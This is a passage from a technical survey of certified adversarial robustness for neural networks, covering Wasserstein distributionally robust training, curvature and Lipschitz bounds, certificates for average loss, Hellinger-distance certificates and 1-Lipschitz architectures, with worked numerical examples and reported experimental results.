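Later work has tried to avoid both the smoothness condition and the fixed price. Bai and colleagues start from a budget and ask what happens when it is small. Let δ be the limit on the root of the average squared move, measured in the maximum norm. The worst average loss is then approximately

(ordinary average loss) + δ √(E‖∇ₓL‖₁²),

with an error that shrinks faster than δ. This formula requires the loss to be Lipschitz but does not require a finite gradient-Lipschitz constant.

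To first order, the worst distribution moves every pixel of an image by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss, and this amount is proportional to the image's value of ‖∇ₓL‖₁. If two equally likely images have values of 3 and 1, the root mean square is √5, so the first image moves by 3δ/√5 ≈ 1.34δ per pixel and the second by δ/√5 ≈ 0.45δ. A per-input adversary would move both by δ.

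The square root depends on the whole training set and changes with every weight update, so Bai and colleagues estimate it from a random 10% of the data, keep a running average, and give each batch of images its share of the budget. They use the method to fine-tune networks that other researchers had already trained to resist per-input attacks. On CIFAR-10, this generally improved robustness to the average-budget adversary while preserving robustness to the per-input one. The gains were smaller for networks trained on tens of millions of synthetic images. The formula is an approximation whose error has no stated bound, so it does not certify robustness.

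Entropic smoothing instead replaces the maximum inside φ_γ with a smooth average over random perturbations, weighted toward the more damaging ones. Training can then estimate gradients by sampling, without finding the exact maximum. Le (2025) proves in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* that these approximate gradients converge to subgradients of the original problem as the smoothing vanishes, which yields convergence guarantees for stochastic gradient methods.

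*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) extends the idea to problems whose solution must lie in a given set. It combines the sampled gradients with the Frank–Wolfe method, which at each step finds the point in the set that minimises a linear approximation of the objective and moves the current solution part of the way towards that point.

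## Bounds on how fast a network's gradient changes

WRM's guarantee holds only if the penalty γ exceeds β, the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient. Without a proven upper bound on β, gradient ascent may have stopped at a local maximum below the global one, so the computed penalised robust loss may be too low and any guarantee that relies on it may be false.

The second-derivative check that Sinha and colleagues suggest can miss this problem. Suppose that shifting one input value by u gives a loss of σ(10(u − 1)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, and that the penalty is γu²/2 with γ = 0.5. At u = 0 the second derivative of the loss is 0.0045, far below γ, so the example passes the check. Gradient ascent from there stops at a shift of about 0.001, where the loss has hardly risen. The true maximum is at a shift of about 1.26, where the loss minus the penalty is 0.53. Between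 these two points the second derivative of the loss reaches 9.6, so the problem is concave everywhere only if γ is at least 9.6.

### The composition rule

A network is a chain of simple functions, so we can bound the constants of the parts and combine them. Let h(x) = f(g(x)), where f and g have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g and gradient-Lipschitz constants β_f and β_g. For functions with several outputs, the gradient becomes the Jacobian J, the matrix of all first derivatives, and we measure its changes in the spectral norm. By the chain rule, J_h(x) = J_f(g(x)) J_g(x). Both factors change between x and x′, and we can change them one at a time:

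J_h(x) − J_h(x′) = [J_f(g(x)) − J_f(g(x′))] J_g(x) + J_f(g(x′)) [J_g(x) − J_g(x′)].

The points g(x) and g(x′) are at most L_g‖x − x′‖ apart, so the first bracket has norm at most β_f L_g‖x − x′‖. It multiplies J_g(x), whose norm is at most L_g. The last term is at most L_f β_g‖x − x′‖. Therefore

β_h ≤ β_f L_g² + L_f β_g.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) prove this rule for general p-norms in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. The square appears because stretching by g both makes h steeper and makes the slope of f change faster as x changes. If f(z) = z² and g(x) = 3x, the rule gives 2 × 3² = 18, which equals the second derivative of h(x) = 9x².

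### Smooth activations

| Activation | Lipschitz constant | Gradient-Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | none |
| ELU | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 1 | 0.77 |
| Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.096 |

The slope of softplus is the sigmoid function, so softplus's gradient-Lipschitz constant is the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant, 0.25. The sigmoid's two constants are low partly because of its scale. Multiplying it by 4 gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1, the same as softplus, but gradient-Lipschitz constant 0.38, which is worse.

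Softplus, log(1 + eᵏᶻ)/k, can also approximate ReLU. It is never more than 0.69/k above ReLU, but its gradient-Lipschitz constant is k/4. At k = 100, the two functions differ by less than 0.007 everywhere, and the constant is 25.

Pooling matters too. Max-pooling has kinks, like ReLU, whereas average pooling is linear and has a gradient-Lipschitz constant of zero.

For a layer that multiplies by W and applies an activation with constant β_σ, the composition rule gives the bound β_σ‖W‖₂². Entesari and colleagues tighten this bound. The slope of each unit depends only on its own row of weights, so they can replace one factor of ‖W‖₂ with the length of the longest row. If W has 100 identical rows of length 1, its spectral norm is 10, and the bound falls from 100β_σ to 10β_σ.

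### Cross-entropy on top of the scores

Let p be the vector of class probabilities that the network computes from its scores, and let e_y be the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is p − e_y. Its length stays below √2 and approaches that bound as the probability of a single wrong class approaches 1.

The matrix of second derivatives is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Along a unit vector v, the curvature is the variance of an entry of v drawn with probabilities p. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this fact for a short proof that the curvature is at most ½. Numbers in an interval of width w have variance at most w²/4, and the entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that ½ is the best possible constant and lists many earlier papers that used 1.

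For a network F, the composition rule then gives

β ≤ √2 β_F + ½ L_F².

### A two-layer network

Take F(x) = W₂ ELU(W₁x), where both matrices have spectral norm 2. The hidden layer has Lipschitz constant 2 and gradient-Lipschitz constant 1 × 2² = 4. Multiplying by W₂ at most doubles both, so L_F ≤ 4 and β_F ≤ 8. The loss therefore has

β ≤ 8√2 + ½ × 16 ≈ 19.3.

If the cost is the plain squared distance, γ would have to exceed half of this, about 9.7. Sinha and colleagues used γ = 2 for a two-dimensional toy problem and about 0.37 for MNIST.

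The bound is conservative partly because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. The gradient p − e_y is longest when the network is certain of a wrong class, while cross-entropy curves most when two classes are equally likely. With two classes, bounding both terms at the same probabilities lowers the bound from 19.3 to about 14.7. For an image that the network labels correctly with 99% confidence, the same calculation gives 0.43. A small γ can therefore pass the test at most training images, even though the search may move an image to a point where the loss curves more.

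Depth makes the global bound much worse because the bound depends on the square of the Lipschitz constant. With four linear layers of norm 2 and ELUs between them, the bound is about 445, and with ten it is about 2 million. If every norm is 1, each additional layer adds only √2, and the bound for ten layers is 13.2.

### Bounds in the 2020 revision of the WRM paper

Sinha and colleagues added a similar layer-by-layer bound in May 2020, in a revision of their paper with Riccardo Volpi as a new co-author. They use 1 instead of ½ for cross-entropy, which would give 27.3 in the two-layer example. They also ran a test on MNIST with γ large enough for the guarantee to apply. The attack in the last column is PGD with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel.

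| Training | Bound on β | Test error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.5% |
| WRM, γ = 1 | 1,230,000 | 1.5% | 11.2% |
| WRM, γ = 10⁷ | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.6% |
| Ordinary, strong weight penalty | 576 | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| WRM, γ = 1, strong weight penalty | 587 | 11.7% | 36.4% |
| WRM, γ = 1,000, strong weight penalty | 804 | 11.5% | 43.6% |

With γ = 1, WRM made the network much harder to attack, but γ was far below the bound it must exceed for the guarantee to hold. With γ = 10⁷ the guarantee held, but the adversary hardly moved the images and the network was as fragile as an ordinary one. Penalising large weights lowers the bound but also the accuracy. Sinha and colleagues looked for a setting with γ above the bound, a test error below 10% and a clear gain in robustness over ordinary training, but found none. A milder weight penalty without WRM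 had cut the error under attack to 31.8%, with a test error of 4.5%.

These results do not show that the search fails when γ = 1. The true β may be far below 1.2 million, but the bound is too loose to tell.

They did satisfy the condition on a larger problem, recognising 120 dog breeds in the Stanford Dogs photographs, but only by letting the adversary alter extracted features instead of pixels. The bounds for the full ResNet-50 network were useless, even with smooth activations. They therefore used a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-50 to extract features and trained a small ELU classifier on them. The bound for this classifier was 822.5, and they chose γ = 10⁵. The guarantee covers only very small changes to the features. Where the loss has a slope of 1, the worst perturbation has a Euclidean size of about 0.000005.

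### Certificates from curvature

A bound on curvature can also certify a single prediction. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use it to search for the nearest point on the decision boundary. Let D(x) be the lead of the top class over a rival. The nearest boundary point x′ minimises ½‖x′ − x‖₂² subject to D(x′) = 0, which is hard because D can have any shape. Singla and Feizi replace the constraint with a price η ≥ 0 and minimise

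½‖x′ − x‖₂² + ηD(x′)

over all x′. At every boundary point the second term is zero, so this minimum is never more than half the squared distance to the boundary. Each η therefore gives a lower bound on that distance.

The distance term curves upwards by 1 in every direction. If D never curves downwards by more than κ, this upward curvature cancels D's downward curvature for every η up to 1/κ, so the sum is convex and gradient descent can find its minimum. The certificate uses the η in this range that gives the largest lower bound. WRM relies on the same cancellation of curvature.

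When the minimiser for this η lies on the boundary, the lower bound equals half the minimiser's squared distance from x. No boundary point can then be closer, so the bound is exact. This happens whenever κ times the true distance from x to the boundary is less than the slope of D at the nearest boundary point.

Suppose D(u) = 1 − u − u²/2, where u is the shift in a single input value, so κ = 1. At η ≈ 0.42, the minimum lies at u ≈ 0.73, where the lead is zero, so 0.73 is the true distance. If we could prove only that κ is at most 10, η could not exceed 0.1, and the best lower bound on the distance would be 0.43.

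For a network with one hidden layer, the second derivatives of D form the matrix W₁ᵀ diag(v ⊙ σ″) W₁, where v contains the differences between the two classes' last-layer weights, σ″ contains the second derivatives of the activations, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Only σ″ depends on the input, so replacing each entry of v ⊙ σ″ with its largest or smallest possible value bounds the curvature everywhere. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi add up one term per hidden layer, each containing the square of a product of layer norms. This bound becomes looser as depth grows.

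### Training for low curvature

Singla and Feizi added the curvature bound to the training loss as a penalty. On MNIST, they tested sigmoid networks with two, three and four layers and 1,024 units per layer. Without the penalty, the search found the exact nearest boundary point for 2.2%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the images, respectively. With the penalty, these shares rose to 44.2%, 22.6% and 19.5%, while test accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3 percentage points.

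A related method searches for the perturbation of a fixed size that lowers the lead most. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, it found a provably worst perturbation for every image when the networks had low curvature. Singla and Feizi contrast this result with the NP-hardness results for ReLU networks. But a smooth activation alone was not enough, since the method succeeded for only 5% of the images on the ordinary two-layer network and for none on the deeper ones.

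The curvature certificate depends heavily on the penalty. For a four-layer network with ordinary training, its mean certified radius was 0.005, compared with 0.20 from CROWN. With a small penalty, the mean radius rose to 1.05 for the curvature certificate and 0.41 for CROWN. The penalty also raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 0% to 89.6%, and adding training on the worst perturbations raised it to 93.4%.

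Singla and Feizi compared their full method, with softplus networks, against CROWN-IBP and a method based on Wong and Kolter's relaxation at the larger radius of 1.58. Their method's certified accuracy on MNIST was 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% for two, three and four layers, while the best competing result was about 45% at each depth. The lead was narrower on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, for example 49.6% against 48.1% with four layers.

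These figures may be too high because Singla and Feizi checked only the runner-up class unless they state otherwise. A third class with a lower score can still have a closer boundary if its score rises faster.

Local curvature bounds added little. They raised the mean radius from 0.50 to 0.58 for an ordinary two-layer network, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 for one trained with the penalty. For deeper networks, a simple local version gave no significant improvement.

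### Later curvature bounds

Scaling up all scores raises both the curvature and the Lipschitz constant without moving the decision boundary. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore measures curvature as the size of the second derivatives divided by the length of the gradient. It bounds this ratio using the normalised curvatures and slopes of the individual layers, and uses the bound to guide training.

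Entesari and colleagues replaced Singla and Feizi's search with a formula. Let s be the length of the gradient of D at x, and β the gradient-Lipschitz constant of D. A perturbation of size r lowers the lead by at most sr + ½βr², so the prediction is safe up to

r = (√(s² + 2βD(x)) − s) / β.

The certificate is the smallest such radius over all rival classes. Computing it requires one gradient per rival class and no search. With the same curvature bound, though, the search can give a larger radius because it uses the network's actual scores away from x.

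The formula gives a larger radius than the Lipschitz certificate only if β is small enough. Suppose the lead is 0.8, its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its slope at x is 0.2. The Lipschitz certificate then gives a radius of 0.8, while the formula gives 1.43 if β = 0.5, 0.8 if β = 2, and 0.42 if β = 8. The curvature bound helps when the network's slope at x is well below its Lipschitz constant and stays low for some distance.

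A certificate at x can also use constants smaller than the global ones. It only compares x with other points, so one of the two points in the definition of a Lipschitz constant can stay fixed at x. For tanh at x = 2, this lowers the constant from 1 to 0.58. Entesari and colleagues call this an anchored Lipschitz constant and apply the same idea to the gradient.

On CIFAR-10, they trained a six-layer fully connected network with a curvature penalty and certified 52.1% of the test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Dynamic margin maximization, a Lipschitz-based method from 2023, reached 42.7% with the same architecture. Huang and colleagues' local Lipschitz bounds had already certified 54.3% with a different network.

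The same inequality can prove that an attack will succeed. Moving x by r against the gradient of D leaves a lead of at most D(x) − sr + ½βr², so the prediction must change if this is negative for some r. For another six-layer network, this gave an upper limit of 49.7% on robust accuracy at 36/255, and the certificates gave a lower limit of 47.2%. PGD had already given a tighter upper limit of 48.5%, but the proof has the advantage of needing no attack search.

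Entesari and colleagues also combined the penalty with layers built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, for which the curvature bound is a sum over the layers. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced ordinary accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2% but raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 46.6% at a radius of 36/255 and from 26.5% to 31.6% at 108/255.

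## Certificates for the average loss and how they fared in experiments

Curvature bounds can certify single predictions. Sinha and colleagues instead used smoothness to derive an upper bound on the average loss under any distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the true one. The bound covers data that drift slightly after training, and it limits how much an attacker can raise the average loss by shifting the data distribution within that ball.

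### The certificate

By the duality theorem behind WRM, the worst average loss within a budget ρ is at most γρ plus the average penalised robust loss, for any price γ. But that average is over the true distribution P₀, and in practice we have only a sample of n examples. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the loss always lies between −M and M, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ

max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[L] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + εₙ(t).

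The first two terms are easy to compute once the inner search has found the worst point for each example. The last, the statistical term, accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. For t = 5, the inequality holds with probability above 99%.

The certificate holds for all weights θ, budgets ρ and penalties γ at the same time, so one can train a network with one penalty, certify it with another, and choose the budget after seeing the results.

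This generality makes the statistical term large. Training chooses weights that do well on the sample, so the trained network's average loss on the sample tends to be lower than its expected loss on new data. To account for this, the proof uses a finite set of representative networks such that every possible network has nearly the same loss as one of them at every input. The size of the smallest such set is called a covering number, and the statistical term grows with the square root of its logarithm. For a network with d weights in a bounded set and a loss that is Lipschitz in the weights, the term is of order √(d/n).

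### Where the bound is tightest

For a given γ, the inner search moves each training example to its worst point. The average transport cost of these moves is the *achieved robustness level*, written ρ̂. At ρ = ρ̂, the penalties inside φ_γ cancel γρ̂, so the first two terms add up to the average loss at the shifted points. The shifted sample is a distribution within transport cost ρ̂ of the original sample, so no smaller number could bound the worst case over the ball around the original sample.

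In the earlier quadratic example, a shift of u raises the loss by u + u²/2, and at γ = 3 the worst shift is 0.5. This shift has a transport cost of 0.125 and raises the penalised loss by 0.25. The certificate for ρ = 0.125 is therefore a rise of 0.25 + 3 × 0.125 = 0.625, which equals the loss increase from this shift, 0.5 + 0.125.

For other budgets, the certificate at γ = 3 is still valid but too high. If every input has the same loss curve, the true worst-case rise is √(2ρ) + ρ.

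| Budget ρ | True worst rise | Certificate at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The certificate is a straight line in ρ that touches the true curve at ρ̂. Changing γ moves the point of contact. At γ = 6, for example, the certificate for ρ = 0.02 falls from 0.31 to the true value of 0.22.

The level ρ̂ depends on the training sample. A second theorem shows that it is close to the level that the same weights and penalty γ would give on the whole population, again with a difference of order √(d/n). The proof uses the fact that, when γ > β, the worst points move only gradually as the weights change. The population level is zero only if the loss has zero slope at almost every input, so with enough data, any network that responds to its input has a positive ρ̂.

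### The test-set version

The duality theorem applies to any distribution, including one that consists only of the test examples. With the average now taken over the test set,

average robust loss ≤ worst average loss within ρ of the test set ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ.

The adversary on the left has a separate budget of ρ for each image. There is no statistical term because the statement covers only the test set and its neighbours, not the population.

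A held-out test set can also support a claim about the population, with a much smaller error term than a training sample gives. If we fix the network and γ before looking at the test images, we don't need covering numbers, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, is enough. For a loss between 0 and M and 10,000 test images, it adds 0.015M at 99% confidence, or about 0.08 when M = 5.

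### From average loss to errors

A bound on the average loss can be converted into a bound on how often the classifier fails. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so if the average loss is at most C, the share of misclassified inputs is at most C/0.69. A certificate of 0.07 therefore limits errors to about 10% under every distribution in the ball. Certificates above 0.69 put no limit on the error rate.

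We cannot tell from the average robust loss which images are safe. An average of 0.1 over 1,000 images could come from a loss of 0.1 on every image, with all of them certified, or from a loss of 0.01 on 900 images and 0.91 on the other 100. In the second case, an attack may succeed on any of those 100.

We can also certify a single image by applying the test-set inequality to that image alone. Its robust loss for a budget ρ is at most γρ + φ_γ, and if this sum is below log 2, no perturbation of Euclidean size up to √(2ρ) can change the correct prediction. With γ = 2 and φ_γ = 0.2, a budget of 0.24 gives a sum of 0.68 and certifies a radius of about 0.69.

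### Experiments on synthetic rings

Sinha and colleagues first tested WRM on points drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in the plane. Points within √2 of the origin formed one class, and points further out formed the other. They removed points between about 1.09 and 1.84 from the origin, which left a wide gap between the classes. The network had two hidden layers, of four and two units, with either ReLUs or ELUs.

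The experiments compared ordinary training, training against a one-step attack, and WRM with γ = 2. For a fair comparison, the one-step attack could move each point at most the root mean square distance that WRM's adversary had moved the points. This limit was √ρ̂ because the transport cost in these experiments was the squared distance.

About 70% of the points belonged to the inner class, so an adversary gains most by pushing inner points outwards, and a robust classifier should place its boundary further out. WRM did this with both activations, more than the other two methods. Its boundary was close to a circle with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs, which Sinha and colleagues attributed to the lack of a guarantee for ReLUs. Another possible explanation is that ReLU networks have boundaries made of straight pieces, and a network with so few units can't approximate a circle well however it is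 trained.

They then plotted the certificate for the ELU network alongside its worst average loss on test data. To find that loss, they ran the penalised search on the test points with many different penalty weights. Each weight gives one point on the true curve, made up of the achieved level and the average loss at the shifted points. The certificate was almost tight near the level achieved in training and stayed above the curve at other levels.

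### Experiments on MNIST

The experiment on handwritten digits used a network with three convolutional layers and ELUs. It compared WRM with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training: the one-step attack, an iterated version of it, and PGD. The iterative methods all took 15 inner steps, and the adversarial methods again had a budget matched to the level WRM achieved. All five networks classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly, so robustness at this level had little effect on ordinary accuracy.

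Every adversarially trained network made fewer errors than the ordinary one under PGD attacks in both the Euclidean and maximum norms, and the one trained with WRM made the fewest. These 15-step attacks are fairly weak, so the true worst-case errors may be higher for all five networks.

When Sinha and colleagues halved γ to give the adversary a larger budget, concavity failed more often and the methods differed less clearly. In a related test, they kept the attacker's γ fixed and varied the γ used in training. Lowering the training γ improved robustness by less and less, as one would expect if the inner search finds the true maximum less often.

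The experiments also measured how far an adversary would move the test images under a given penalty for moving them. A small distance means the loss is nearly flat around the images. The average distance, measured as transport cost, differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was lowest for WRM at nearly all penalties. This comparison favours WRM because WRM trains against this kind of adversary.

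Sinha and colleagues also compared the networks visually. They lowered the penalty for altering a handwritten 8 until each network misclassified it. The network trained on the iterated attack labelled its altered digit a 2, the PGD network a 0, and the other three networks a 3. The researchers thought WRM's altered digits, in this and other examples, looked like plausible members of the new class, but they did not test this impression with other viewers.

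Sinha and colleagues compared Euclidean WRM with the three adversarial methods trained in the maximum norm, limiting those methods' perturbations to the average maximum-norm size of WRM's. WRM matched them when the training budget was small. With a large budget, it made fewer errors on unaltered images and under imperceptible attacks, but more under large attacks, especially those in the maximum norm. The way the budgets were matched may partly explain this pattern. A Euclidean adversary concentrates its changes on a few pixels, so its perturbations are large in the maximum norm, and the competing methods trained against an adversary that could change every pixel by that amount. A version of WRM built for the maximum norm showed similar trends.

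Outside classification, Sinha and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a cart. Under stronger gravity, an agent trained with worst-case disturbances kept the pole up for an average of 398.5 of 400 steps, compared with 189.8 for an ordinary agent.

### Objections to the certificate

The plotted certificates leave out the statistical term, as the captions state. For a network with 100,000 weights trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images, the factor √(d/n) in that term is 1.3, before multiplication by constants that include the size of the weight set. This is already above 0.69, so the full certificate could not rule out that the network misclassifies everything. The plots therefore illustrate the duality theorem well but do not show a guarantee for the population.

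Sinha and colleagues concede that the bounds may be too large for "security-critical applications", but argue that most learning theory for deep networks has the same problem and that such bounds still give some comfort that the method works with enough data. They suggest that margin-based complexity measures could improve on covering numbers. Their test-set certificate is a better answer because it has no statistical term.

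The test-set version still needs the true inner maximum for every image, and this seems to me​ the more serious difficulty.

If the search stops at a lower peak for 2% of the images and underestimates each of their penalised losses by 5, the true bound is 0.1 higher than the computed one, which allows another 14 percentage points of errors. The plots cannot show such a failure, because the same kind of search produced both the certificate and the worst-case loss it was compared with.

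Raising γ above a proven bound on β removes this risk, but the certificate then covers only very small perturbations. Any claim about errors requires γρ to be below 0.69, so the adversary's root mean square distance, √(2ρ), must be below √(1.39/γ). For the MNIST network with a proven bound of 1.23 million, this limits the distance to about 0.001, while the average MNIST image has a Euclidean length of 9.2. The strong weight penalty lowered the bound to 587, which would allow a distance of up to 0.05, but the penalty also greatly reduced accuracy.

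### A bound from the Lipschitz constant

A simpler certificate avoids the inner search altogether. Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, objected that the certificate of Sinha and colleagues is difficult to work with in practice and had led them to choose settings by heuristics. They take the distance itself as the transport cost, instead of half its square. If the loss has Lipschitz constant K as a function of the input, moving some probability a distance d raises its loss by at most Kd. An average move of ρ therefore raises the average loss by at most Kρ, and

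worst average loss ≤ ordinary average loss + ρK.

This works for ReLU networks, since it requires no bound on how fast the gradient changes.

For a loss that is convex in the input, such as cross-entropy on a linear classifier, Cranko and colleagues prove that a bound of this form is exact when changing labels would use too much of the adversary's budget. It is exact because the adversary can move a little probability very far. For example, the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) has K = 1. With all the data at u = 4 and a budget of ρ = 0.1, moving everything by 0.1 raises the average loss by only 0.002. Moving 1% of the probability by 10 raises it by 0.06, and moving 0.1% by 100 raises it by 0.096, close to the limit of 0.1. Pixel values have a fixed range, which rules out such long moves, so the bound can be much too high for images.

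A deep network's loss is usually not convex in the input, so Cranko and colleagues split the network into its hidden layers and its last layer. If the hidden layers stretch distances by at most a factor A, they map a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the inputs into a ball of radius Aρ around the features. The convex result then applies to the last layer. The final bound is the average loss plus the product of ρ, A and the Lipschitz constant of the last layer's loss. The product of the layers' norms can replace A.

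Researchers had already penalised large layer norms in training, choosing the strength of the penalty by trial and error. This bound turns that practice into a guarantee, with the strength determined by the budget ρ. Cranko and colleagues also replace the product of l layer norms with the average of their l-th powers, which is never smaller and closely resembles an existing penalty. The replacement is loose if the norms differ. For two layers with norms 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and the average of the squares is about 50.

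The paper gives the norm of the last layer's weight matrix W as a bound on the Lipschitz constant of its cross-entropy loss, but in the Euclidean norm the bound should be √2‖W‖₂. For example, with a single input x and scores x and −x, ‖W‖₂ is √2, but the slope of the loss approaches 2 in magnitude.

Which of the two certificates is better depends on the adversary's budget r, the root mean square distance by which it may move the data. Suppose the loss has slope s at every data point. With the best choice of γ, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues bounds the rise in average loss by sr + ½βr², while the Lipschitz certificate bounds it by Kr. For the two-layer ELU network of the previous section, K is at most 5.7 and β at most 19.3. If s = 0.1, the bounds at r = 0.05 are 0.03 and 0.28, so the certificate of Sinha and colleagues is far better. At r = 1 they are 9.8 and 5.7, both too large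 to be useful.

The worst average loss is at least the average robust loss with this transport cost too. Training on the bound of Cranko and colleagues therefore also limits the loss that adversarial training is meant to reduce.

### Giving up smoothness

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) drops all assumptions about the network and requires only that the loss be bounded. The loss can therefore be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss the error rate. This is possible because the paper measures the distance between distributions differently.

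The Hellinger distance H compares how much probability two distributions p and q give to each input:

H² = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)².

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no inputs. If we treat the square roots of the probabilities as the coordinates of an arrow, every distribution becomes an arrow of length 1, and two distributions at distance H form an angle θ with cos θ = 1 − H². Weber and colleagues use this geometry to bound the average loss under q from the mean and variance of the loss under p. For error rates, their formula simplifies. Write the original error rate as sin²α. Then the error rate under any distribution at distance H or less is at most

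sin²(α + θ), as long as α + θ is at most 90 degrees.

For a classifier with 5% errors, α is 12.9 degrees. A Hellinger distance of 0.1 corresponds to a θ of 8.1 degrees, so the error rate can rise to at most 12.9%. At a distance of 0.3, it can rise to at most 37%. These limits are exact, because a distribution can reach them by containing more of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

Computing the certificate requires only the classifier's losses on a sample. Because the network is fixed in advance, the sampling error does not depend on the number of weights. Weber and colleagues could therefore apply the certificate, with 99% confidence, to EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and to the language model BERT on Yelp reviews. They report the first non-trivial certificates of this kind for ImageNet.

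In a test of 100,000 random changes to the class frequencies of CIFAR-10 and Yelp, every error rate stayed within the bounds, usually with a clear gap. Random changes rarely produce the worst case, and the certificate also covers many shifts other than changes in class frequency.

The bound was much tighter on a version of MNIST with coloured digits. In training, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 red, and the classifier learned to rely on colour. The test data had the colours swapped, and Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets in varying proportions. The bound was close to the measured error because, for a classifier with no errors on the training colours, the formula gives an error limit equal to the share of swapped digits, and a classifier that relies on colour gets nearly all of those wrong.

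Weber and colleagues also compared their Hellinger certificate with the two Wasserstein certificates on synthetic data from a mixture of Gaussians, shifting all points by the same vector. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became useless as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein certificates loosened for wider and deeper networks, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

This comparison suits the Hellinger distance, because broad Gaussians overlap after a small shift. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, a shift of 0.5 gives a Hellinger distance of only 0.18. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the same shift gives a distance of almost exactly 1, and the certificate places no limit on the error rate. The same happens if an adversary slightly changes one pixel in each of a finite set of images, since none of the altered images occurs in the original set.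 The Hellinger certificate therefore covers changes in how often each kind of input occurs, but gives no guarantee against adversarial perturbations unless something, such as added random noise, makes the original and altered data overlap.

Even for ordinary drift, a user has to know how far the new data are from the old. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from samples is still largely an open problem for realistic data.

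## Networks built to have a small known Lipschitz constant

Most of the methods so far bound the sensitivity of a network after training, and the bound is often far too high. A 1-Lipschitz network is instead built so that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network then does too, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. One run of the network gives both the prediction and the certificate.

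Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero only about 0.07 away from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

The Lipschitz constraint does not limit which decision boundaries are possible. With two classes, the signed distance from an input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz function. A network that used this function as its score difference would certify the exact distance at every input. The difficulty is finding layers that can approximate such a function and a loss that leads training towards it.

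### Orthogonal weights

Keeping every layer's constant at or below 1 makes the certificate valid, but the product bound can still be loose. The matrices diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1) both have spectral norm 1, but their product has norm 0.1.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, so all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every vector. Products of orthogonal matrices are also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for the linear layers at any depth. Gradients also keep their length as they pass back through these layers.

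Limiting the weights does not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant if the network contains normalisation layers. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation over a batch of examples, so a channel that varies little is multiplied by a large factor. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant can then grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and the activations are linear.

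### A penalty in the loss

The least intrusive way to control the Lipschitz constants is to add a term to the training loss. One version, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* credits to Yoshida and Miyato, penalises the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms. This pushes down the largest singular value of each layer but does not raise the small ones.

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, push all the singular values towards 1. Their penalty for each layer is

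(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. But the classification loss pulls the weights away again at every update, and there is time for only a few corrective steps, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal without reaching it. Twenty layers with a norm of 1.05 have a product of 2.65, and a valid certificate has to use that figure instead of 1.

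Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, penalise the product of the layer norms directly. They argue that this bound is loose only when training does nothing to tighten it. The earlier matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) have a product of norms of 100, but two identity matrices compute the same function with a product of 1, with or without a ReLU in between. Large networks have many such equivalent weight settings, so an optimiser can often lower the bound while hardly changing the function. For deep linear networks that compute the identity, Kuang and colleagues prove that the smallest possible product is 1, the true Lipschitz constant, and that a network reaches it exactly when the singular values within each matrix are all equal.

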